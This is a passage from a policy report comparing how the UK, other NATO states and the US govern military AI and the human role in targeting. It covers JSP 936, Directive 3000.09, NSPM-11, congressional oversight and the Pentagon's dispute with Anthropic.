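| Involve users in development and testing | Must | Have officers try the screen, ideally at the pace they will face |
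| Monitor performance in use | Must | Find out how many proposals were wrong, including approved ones |
| Identify other sources of information and their origin | Should | Give the officer something to compare with the software's advice |
| Have an expert make extra checks on output behind important or risky decisions | Should | Send some or all proposals to a second analyst |

The two recommended measures would do the most to help the officer with an individual target. A team that had considered both could leave them out and still meet its compulsory duties. The compulsory analysis of who does what might expose the problem, but only if the team is honest about what an officer can do in six minutes.

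Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe the kind of error these measures are meant to catch. In the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school, allegedly because it relied on outdated data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people checking it missed the mistake.

The risk rating can be too low, particularly for System B, because teams calculate it from residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and working as intended. System B's main safeguard is the officer. Suppose 5% of the system's proposals are wrong, or 6 in a shift of 120. If the team assumes that the officer catches 90% of the errors, it will expect 0.6 wrong targets to get through per shift. If the officer catches only half, 3 get through, five times as many. The optimistic assumption could lower the rating from severe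 to moderate, which would let the organisation that wants the software approve it without sending it to the top of the ministry. Human control that is only nominal can therefore lower a system's rating when it should prompt more scrutiny. An approver should ask for a trial that measures how many errors officers catch at the planned pace.

JSP 936 also gives special attention to "AI in kinetic effects", where kinetic effects are roughly the physical destruction that weapons cause. System B seems to qualify because it only proposes strikes, though a team under time pressure could argue otherwise.

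### How the principles lose force on the way down

The principle that a duty holder can refuse became weaker as it moved from policy into rules. The 2022 policy states it plainly, but the published part of JSP 936 does not repeat it. The policy still applies, and JSP 936 builds on it, but a team working only from JSP 936 could miss the principle.

The ministry also softened the rulebook as a whole by calling JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" in its cover note, because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Teams that cannot meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how they will comply, so "must" in JSP 936 does not always mean that a system has to comply before anyone uses it. This is reasonable for a new set of rules, and probably better than having rules that teams would ignore.

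The UK Ministry of Defence was slow to put the principles into practice. According to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024*, the ministry had only recently issued JSP 936 internally, nearly two years after announcing the principles, and its organisations were still nominating the officials who would be accountable for AI ethics. UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI* reported in 2025 that every major organisation had appointed a senior officer to this role. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the detailed risk assessment toolkit, is not public, so outsiders cannot see how a team is supposed to rate risk.

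Central checking also seems thin in places. JSP 936 requires staff to label documents they produce with AI, though it exempts common office tools where the risk is low. In November 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the ministry keeps no central record of AI use in such documents and leaves staff to verify what the software produces. Without that record, the ministry cannot easily tell whether staff follow the labelling rule. Labelling documents is a minor matter compared with targeting, and this gap does not show that the ministry is equally relaxed about weapons.

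### Criticism from Parliament and the ministry's reply

In December 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published its report, *Proceed with Caution*. The report concluded that the UK government had not lived up to its promise to be ambitious, safe and responsible. The committee wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout their life and give Parliament enough information to scrutinise the policy.

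The UK Ministry of Defence rejected the proposed definition in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It was concerned that other states and campaigners would treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some of these weapons. This is an understandable negotiating position, but without a definition Parliament cannot easily check Britain's declaration that it has no fully autonomous weapons and will not develop any. JSP 936 describes autonomous systems in general, but that description helps project teams more than it helps Parliament.

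In January 2025 the Commons Defence Committee asked the ministry to adopt AI faster, whereas another committee had asked for more caution. In its report on AI in defence, the Defence Committee found a gap between the ministry's rhetoric and reality, and complained that the ministry still treated AI as a novelty. The two committees' requests are compatible, but faster adoption was easier to turn into targets.

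### Faster adoption in 2025 and 2026

The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, with a basic version by 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *AI and defence insights from the Strategic Defence Review 2025*. The web is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026 by RUSI, a London defence research institute, argues that the web's success depends on aligning organisations, technology, trust and operational focus. If the army connected System B to the web, the system's proposals could reach more weapons more quickly. The team would then have to examine the human role again, because the context of use would be new.

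British companies are already working on software of this kind. In July 2025 the ministry invited bids for AI to support the "Decide" step of the army's targeting, and 26 companies later won contracts, according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*. The campaign group calls the ministry's wording on human involvement "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That criticism is fair to the phrase alone but less fair to the whole policy, because JSP 936 requires teams to write down what the phrase means for their system. However, the public generally cannot read what the teams wrote.

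National policy now pushes the UK Ministry of Defence to move faster. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* describes a government-wide directive of March 2026 that classed AI as critical to national security and told departments to favour British suppliers. In April the ministry opened a three-month fast-track process for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. A team using the fast track has to fit its risk assessment, legal advice and user trials into a much shorter timetable, or do some of them after signing the contract.

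In an open letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the UK Ministry of Defence's leaders announced a taskforce to speed up AI in intelligence, planning and drone swarms, and promised a new strategic approach to AI. They also want a cultural shift "away from scepticism and occasional use". They promised to develop the legal and ethical framework as one of about 24 actions. The letter does not distinguish between office work, where encouraging staff to try new tools is sensible, and System B, where an officer's scepticism is part of the safeguard.

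Cole and Wilkinson want Andy Burnham's new government to make testing mandatory and to be more open about how it uses military AI. In August and September 2026, Burnham agreed military AI partnerships with Ukraine and the United States. When an MP asked in October how Britain was working with others to regulate military AI, the minister mentioned United Nations discussions, summits and work with NATO allies, but no new rules (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

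### France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada

Four other NATO members have connected their policies in different ways.

| Country | National AI policy | Defence AI policy | Words for the human role | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Strategy of 2018; the report behind it named defence a priority sector | Task force report, 2019 | No "fully autonomous" lethal weapons; commanders assess the situation | The Defence Ethics Committee advises the minister |
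| Germany | Strategy of 2018, updated in 2020, with little on defence | Army position paper, 2019 | Rejects lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely beyond human control | Ministry lawyers review new weapons |
| Netherlands | Strategic Action Plan for AI, 2019 | Defence strategy for data science and AI, 2023–2027 | "Meaningful human control" | A committee advises the minister on the legality of weapons |
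| Canada | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, 2017, mostly funding for research | Defence AI strategy, 2024 | "Appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force | Military lawyers review new weapons |

The checks in the last column mostly concern weapons, so a decision-support system could receive much less scrutiny. France's committee has a wider remit. Persi Paoli and Afina note that the armed forces ministry set it up in January 2020 to consider ethical questions raised by new defence technology in general. They recommend such boards because a board can question a project while it is still a concept. The French committee and Britain's ethics panel can only advise.

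The German wording is the easiest to satisfy because hardly any weapon is entirely beyond human control, since somebody has to build, load and deploy it. Two Dutch advisory bodies explained in 2015 that people can exercise meaningful control in the "wider loop" of planning, when they choose the targets, the weapon and the area. On that view, System A's commander could satisfy the Dutch standard without an abort button, even though that standard sounds stricter than the German one.

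### France's line between fully and partly autonomous weapons

France has drawn the most explicit line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. In an April 2021 opinion, its Defence Ethics Committee described a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, particularly for engaging targets, beyond the framework people set for it, and that can act without a human commander assessing the situation. The committee advised France to renounce these weapons, which the defence minister, Florence Parly, had already rejected in 2019.

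A partly autonomous lethal weapon can still identify, classify and engage targets by itself, but only after a commander has assessed the situation and assigned it these tasks, within limits of time and space. The committee considered such weapons acceptable under conditions concerning command, control, skills, legal compliance and trust.

System A meets Horowitz's definition of an autonomous weapon system but is only partly autonomous on this test, because a commander sets its task and limits. It would move towards the forbidden category if its software could add lorries to the target list or follow a convoy beyond the area the commander set. France's rejection of "fully autonomous weapons" therefore does not cover System A.

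The distinction usefully rules out a weapon that gives itself a new mission. But the ban barely constrains France, because few commanders would want a munition that changes its own orders, and a weapon can do great harm without changing them. For most real weapons, the conditions on partly autonomous systems matter more than the ban.

### When defence rules came first

Judging by the dates, defence AI policy does not always derive from national AI policy. The United States issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, years before it had a national AI strategy. The Dutch government accepted "meaningful human control" in 2016, three years before its national action plan on AI. Canada promised "appropriate human involvement" in its defence policy of June 2017, only months after launching a national strategy that was mainly about research.

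National AI policies have less influence on the human role in weapons than on matters with no earlier history in defence, such as biased data or who may use a chatbot at work. The human role in weapons already had its own history in the law of war and arms control. Armed forces had weapons with autonomous functions, and diplomats had to answer questions about them in Geneva, before most governments thought AI needed a national policy.

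This affects where to look for the rules on a particular system. For System A, the defence policy, the weapons review and the state's statements in the CCW will probably be more useful than the national AI strategy. For System C, which resembles software that airlines use, national standards on data and procurement may supply most of the rules. System B falls between them because it raises the same questions as a weapon but looks like office software.

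### When national policy changes and defence rules stay

Defence rules derived from national policy may not change when that policy does. Canada's government proposed an AI act in 2022 that would have exempted products and activities under the defence minister's control. The bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, but the 2024 defence AI strategy remained in place. In Britain, a new government took office in July 2024 and published its own plan for AI in January 2025. JSP 936, published between those dates, still took its definition of AI from the previous government's 2021 strategy.

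Stable defence rules are useful because a team that needs five years to develop System A cannot redesign the human role after every election. But practice can change greatly while the wording stays the same. The phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" dates from 2022, before the taskforce, the fast lane and the targeting web. If the ministry now expects System B to produce 300 proposals a shift instead of 120, the same policy leaves the officer 2.4 minutes for each.

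The ministry committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026. Until a new version replaces it, a team can avoid some of the drift by recording, along with the phrase, how many proposals an officer may receive, how long each must stay on the screen and what share of errors officers caught in trials. If someone later raises the pace, anyone who checks the file can then see that the approved human role no longer exists.

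## United States policy on autonomy in weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from November 2012. It covers only weapons, but it is more specific about who must approve them than Britain's rulebook, which covers all military AI and leaves each project team to work out the human role. According to Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group, but put no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch also saw no radical change, and called the new text an inadequate response to the risks.

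### What the directive covers

The directive applies throughout the department and to the whole life of a weapon with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, from design to use in combat. It excludes:

- cyber tools
- unarmed vehicles, vessels and aircraft
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser or along a wire
- mines and unexploded ordnance
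- anything that is not a weapon system.

The last exclusion clearly applies to System C and probably to System B. System B's exclusion is open to some argument because the directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may have. If engineers built System B into a missile battery, the directive would presumably cover the two together, but it would probably not cover System B running as separate software on an officer's desk.

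### The classes of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. The supervised weapons in the second row of the table are a kind of autonomous weapon, so they are subject to the same review as other autonomous weapons unless an exemption applies.

| Class | What it does | Example | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | A homing missile fired at a chosen tank | No |
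| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage | A ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, with no operator able to step in | System A | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

An operator can select a group of targets without picking out each one, but it must be a particular group, such as a formation of enemy tanks that a drone has found. The directive's glossary explicitly says that neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank counts as a specific target group, although Just Security treats the exclusion of broad classes, such as any armoured vehicle, as only implied. A commander who sends a munition against the five tanks at the bridge has therefore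 selected its targets, but sending it against any tank in the valley would not count as selecting them.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is blurred in practice. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends as much on the crew's skill and information as on the missile.

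Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. If the software has tracked those tanks throughout, the commander's selection arguably still holds. If it can only recognise that model of tank, the swarm may strike a tank that was never in the formation, and it is hard to see how anyone selected that target.

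### What "appropriate" human judgment involves

The directive's standard for the human role is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The primer also quotes a 2018 US white paper, which noted that the appropriate level could differ even between functions of the same weapon.

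The requirements around this phrase are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources, and the services must certify that operators have had suitable training. An investigator can check most of these requirements without first deciding how much judgment was appropriate.

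Weapons that use AI must also comply with five ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. The principles are worded to cover all of the department's AI, so they apply to Systems B and C as well:

- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
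- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, how it was developed and how to operate it.
- Reliable: each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

System A fits the last principle, "governable", badly because its operator cannot deactivate a munition that has started pursuing tractors. The department could argue that the 30-minute limit is enough, or that units can stop launching more munitions. The directive's definitions give that argument some support, because they treat operator-supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon. This implies that the department might approve others that nobody can override. But an official who took "governable" literally could insist on a radio link to the munition.

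### Neither a ban nor a human-in-the-loop rule

American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service states that the policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the earlier policy. It does not appear in the 2023 directive either.

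A weapon that attacks only what an operator has selected avoids the senior review, so project teams have a strong incentive to keep a person in the loop. Outsiders can easily mistake this incentive for a requirement.

Under the directive, nobody may field an offensive, fully autonomous weapon without senior approval or a waiver, but the text does not show whether officials have granted either. Just Security's reading that the American military does not currently authorise any such weapon therefore goes a little too far.

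### Testing

Every weapon that the directive covers must undergo rigorous and realistic testing, even if it is exempt from senior review and regardless of how the department buys it. Testers must consider an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, look for emergent behaviour (behaviour that nobody designed), and check how well the weapon withstands cyberattack. For AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system with new data.

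Testing continues after the weapon is fielded. When engineers change it, testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or operating environment that call for further tests.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. In its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. This is sensible, since a weapon that never fires has no military use. But it leaves officials to decide what is acceptable. For example, they would have to judge whether to field System A in places where about 15% of its expected matches are civilian vehicles.

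### Senior review before development and before fielding

Autonomous weapons that are not exempt need approval from three senior officials at each of two stages. At each stage, the officials are the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, and two civilian under secretaries.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they verify |
|---|---|---|
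| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman | The design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within intended limits, accounts for risks to non-targets and minimises failures; test plans, plans to follow the AI principles and a preliminary legal review exist |
| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman | Demonstrations have shown that people can exercise appropriate judgment; realistic tests, safety measures, monitoring, training, clear controls and a full legal review are in place |

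The first review examines designs and plans, and the second examines what the builders and testers have demonstrated. Formal development starts fairly late, and in smaller programmes only after the preliminary design review. By then, System A's engineers may already have decided to leave out the radio link. The second review is hard to avoid by relabelling the weapon, because "fielding" covers any operational use, including use of a prototype.

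A working group of officials and military staff supports the reviewers. It can also advise a service on whether its weapon needs a review.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only equipment
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed craft, again by engaging only equipment
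4. autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, which might include jamming a drone.

The defensive exemptions would not cover an automatic gun that defended a base by shooting at people. Such a gun would need senior review even with an operator watching it. A team that relies on any exemption is supposed to document the reason before formal development and again before fielding.

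In a case of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the senior review can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it. Under the directive's wording, the human-judgment standard, the testing duties and the legal review would all still apply. But senior officials would no longer independently check that the service had complied with them, at a time when the service was in the greatest hurry.

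### System A on the flow chart

Suppose the United States owns System A and has never approved a similar system. The directive's flow chart has four questions whose answers could exempt System A from review.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or will forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? | No | It is new, and "any tank in the box" is a type of target |
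| Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends crewed platforms or bases against equipment? | No | Nobody can stop it after launch, and it is for attack |
| Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends uncrewed craft against equipment? | No | The same reasons apply |
| Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment? | No | It has an explosive warhead |

System A therefore needs both reviews. Adding a video link and an abort button would make it operator-supervised but would not exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only those used for defence.

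The army could avoid the review by limiting the munition to particular tanks that an operator had chosen. The munition would then be semi-autonomous, and the project team would only have to document why it qualified as such. If the software also had a setting for "any tank", intended for use in combat, the exemption would no longer apply. The same airframe may need six approvals or none, depending on a software setting and the army's plans. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or field of warfare, must make sure nobody uses an exempt weapon in a way that would have required approval.

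As with legal reviews, the army would need a new approval if System A's algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures changed beyond what the officials had reviewed.

### How often officials conduct the review

There seems to be no public count of senior reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. Even a count of zero could mean either that nobody had proposed such a weapon or that project teams had designed their weapons so that they didn't need review. The second might be a success for the policy or an evasion of it, depending on how crews used the weapons.

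Better evidence exists on whether the department is following its AI principles. The senior reviewers must check a weapon against those principles and against a 2022 plan for putting them into practice, which has 64 lines of effort. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) summarises an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. By April 2026 the department had completed 35 of the 64 lines of effort, or about 55%. Its target for the previous financial year was 76%. In February the responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts, and the main working-level council had gone months without meeting.

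The auditors also found that the department tracked finished tasks but did not measure whether it was applying the principles. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported that officials admitted AI projects, including weapons, do not always follow the guidelines closely. The audit looked at projects for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage, which are close to what System A's classifier does. These findings suggest that reviewers may have less expert help than the directive assumes, though they do not show that an unsafe weapon passed a senior review.

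### The January strategy and "any lawful use"

In January 2026 the department changed related policy but did not amend the directive. Its new AI strategy called for an "AI-first" fighting force and faster use of AI throughout military operations, according to Bureaucracy Times. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to let the department put their AI models to "any lawful use". The Arms Control Association read the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

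The word "lawful" matters because Directive 3000.09 is policy, not a statute. If a contract allows any lawful use and the department decides to put the supplier's model into System A, the directive still requires senior review, but the department can waive the review or rewrite the directive without breaking the contract. Only the law would then protect the supplier, and American law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons. A term allowing any use consistent with both the law and the 2023 version of the directive would have given the supplier more assurance.

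### What NSPM-11 ordered

President Trump went further on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. (The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) The memorandum also replaced President Biden's national security memorandum on AI and criticised earlier administrations for slowing AI adoption with bureaucracy and depending on single suppliers.

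NSPM-11 does not mention human judgment. The updated directive must ensure that the department adopts AI deliberately and that its AI systems respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can correct System A in flight, so a strict reading of this definition would require a link to the munition, while a looser one would accept changes to the next launch.

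The memorandum makes commanders accountable "at every level of command", but the obligations in that paragraph concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It does not assign responsibility for an autonomous weapon that hits the wrong target, so that responsibility has to come from the law of war and the existing directive.

Readers of NSPM-11 broadly agree on its direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The privacy group EPIC is more hostile, accusing the administration in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the coming directive to change the American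 approach to AI-enabled warfare, "potentially radically". However, the memorandum allows the department to keep almost every safeguard in the 2023 text, so the extent of the change depends on the new directive.

### Whether a new directive exists

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No news report up to 2 December appears to mention a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest one available for comparison. The department may have missed the deadline or issued something without publicity. Since 2023, federal law has required it to describe and explain any change to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, so members of Congress might know before the public does. A project team should check the department's directives website before relying on any clause of the 2023 version.

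If a new version of the directive appears, the most informative provisions on the human role will be those covering human judgment, approval, exemptions and waivers. The new version could keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a requirement for every weapon or make it an aim. It could also change the number of officials who must approve a weapon, the list of exemptions or the grounds for a waiver. A change to the definition of "specific target group" could matter more than any of these. If the department allowed a model of tank to count as a specific group, System A would become semi-autonomous and would need no senior review, even though the munition itself had not changed.

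### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande at CSIS make the most far-reaching proposal for the revision, which is to include software that commands munitions in the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The existing definition concerns what a system does, not what it is made of. They therefore argue that software that chooses targets and sends drones to strike them has selected and engaged those targets, while the drones only carry out its decisions.

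In the war in Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. A single small attack drone can need a team of three to six people, so armies want software to take over much of the coordination. The United States already widely uses targeting software. In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense made the Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting, a permanent programme and in effect the central system of the American joint command network.

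The proposal's scope is unclear because Bondar and Mande describe it in two ways. Their definition covers software that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". This would exclude System B as long as an officer really approves each target. But they also write that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include System B and perhaps software that sends ammunition to the front. Requiring six approvals for every such program would overwhelm the reviewers or make the review a formality.

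The narrower version is persuasive. It closes a gap and arguably only clarifies the current text, since drones and the software that directs them together make up a weapon system that selects and engages targets. It would not help System B's officer, who has six minutes per target and too little information. A separate rule for decision-support software, with limits on pace and a duty to measure how many errors people catch, would suit that case better than stretching the definition of a weapon.

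Bondar and Mande want a wider definition partly so that the United States can field autonomous systems faster and learn from using them. They warn that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. But they also write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, so they may somewhat overstate the urgency.

Others are more concerned about who gets hurt. Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth six questions about the revision in June. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, he asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and whether the department had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident so that allies would stop letting American forces use their bases and airspace. Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones for all the services,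 had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Vincent (2026) reported that the letter also covered targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. Hegseth could answer that part without redefining "weapon".

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The revision also has to fit a new organisation. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported Hegseth's announcement of the command on 30 September. It is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with some of the powers of an armed service. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the timetable in a memo of 30 November:

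| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Guidance to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Talks with Congress about the command's powers, including power to buy equipment |
| 7 January 2027 | Nomination of the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Initial operational capability |

A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. If Congress does not pass the legislation, Hegseth can delegate existing powers, according to the memo. The memo's mission statement for the command is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and does not mention human judgment. A mission statement need not repeat every rule, but the people who set the command's goals will probably start from this one.

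The 2023 directive does not quite fit the Autonomous Warfare Command. It makes the military departments, the defence agencies and one combatant command, Special Operations Command, responsible for designing weapons for human judgment, testing them, arranging the legal review and submitting them for approval. Other combatant commanders have duties only as users. If the Autonomous Warfare Command developed its own weapons, the department would need to assign it the developer's duties too. The command would then be both buyer and user, which could speed up fixes when a weapon does not work as intended but would leave fewer outsiders able to object.

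The increase in funding suggests that the reviewers could face a much larger workload. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and its budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, according to CSIS. Much of that money may go to semi-autonomous or unarmed drones that need no senior review. But if even a few dozen designs needed senior review, the same few officials would have to approve each one twice.

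### What Congress has required

Congress has mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons and left the rules to the Department of Defense. Its reporting requirements are in the annual defence acts, which authorise military spending and programmes.

| Defence act | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2024, section 251 | Notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days |
| 2025, section 1066 | Report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons |
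| 2026, section 1061 | Notify Congress of any waiver under the directive |
| 2027, Senate committee draft | Write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and some testing rules into law; report incidents and details of safety tests |

Congress receives notice of a waiver, but the notice does not give it a veto. If the Deputy Secretary waived System A's review, a brigade could be using the munition before the committees had held a hearing. Lawmakers could then question officials, publicize the case as far as secrecy allowed, or cut off funding. The notice still discourages careless waivers, because the official who grants one knows that somebody outside the department will ask why.

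The draft for 2027 goes further because it would put the requirement in a statute, which the department could not repeal by reissuing a directive. In July 2026 its provisions were still proposals in the Senate committee's bill, and they would become law only if they remained in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text does not explain what the human judgment would look like. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions, argued that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". But the phrase that Congress would write into law permits System A to select a tank by algorithm, provided that a person exercised appropriate judgment in launching it. The duty to report incidents might change more in practice, because somebody could check the reports against the test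 results.

A separate bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, would define the "designated commander" of each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over it. Identifying one officer would make responsibility clearer. But that officer might be a general far from the launch who had never heard of the munition, while the battalion commander who set its search area would know far more about it.

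The Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026 that Congress had not passed legislation on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on the models' reliability. At that time, a company had set the most specific public limits on how the Pentagon could use one such model.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It was soon using Anthropic's model, Claude, for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), reports linked Claude to the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked about the department's use of the model, and officials began to worry that the company might object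 to some missions and try to restrict them.

The Pentagon asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow their technology to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its terms but refused to permit two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but argued that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power them.

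The argument that models are not yet reliable enough for weapons would lose its force if tests showed that a model was reliable enough for a particular weapon. A lasting objection to surveillance of citizens has to rest on something other than error rates, because a more reliable surveillance system could do more harm to their liberty.

The department's position was that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces may carry out. One serious argument for this is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither has comparable power over a company's chief executive. Another is that a commander who plans an operation around a piece of software needs to know that it will keep working. NSPM-11 later turned this concern into policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system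 on which American forces depend. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) connected the memorandum directly to the dispute.

On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defence contractors from working with it, with up to six months for the transition. These steps went much further than ending the contract and buying from another supplier, which the government could have done. The Arms Control Association called them unprecedented and coercive. The measures threatened Anthropic's business with firms that had no part in the disagreement, and the need for dependable software does not obviously justify that.

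On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the measures in a federal district court in California and the federal appeals court in Washington. The California court issued a preliminary injunction in the company's favour on 26 March. On 8 April, the Washington court refused Anthropic's request to suspend the measures while its case continued. The Congressional Research Service describes this refusal as "undoing" the injunction, but the rulings came in separate cases and appeals from California normally go to a different court, so the effect may have been less simple. Neither ruling was a final judgment on whether the government had acted lawfully. This account is current to 21 April 2026, and later decisions may have changed the position.

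The department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about who could rule out such use in the future.

### What a supplier's terms can add

A contract can limit uses and agencies that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. The directive does not address domestic surveillance, probably excludes System B and does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency. A supplier can write the same limit into every sale, whichever agency is buying. The limit also stays in place if the Pentagon rewrites the directive, at least until the contract ends.

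A company's restrictions on military use need to be worded as carefully as a treaty. Suppose the company that makes System A's classifier forbids its use in "fully autonomous weapons". The ban would cover System A under the American definition of an autonomous weapon, but not under the French definition of a fully autonomous weapon, which must be able to change its own rules. If the company copied the American definition, it would also ban use in the ship's gun that shoots down missiles, which it may not have intended.

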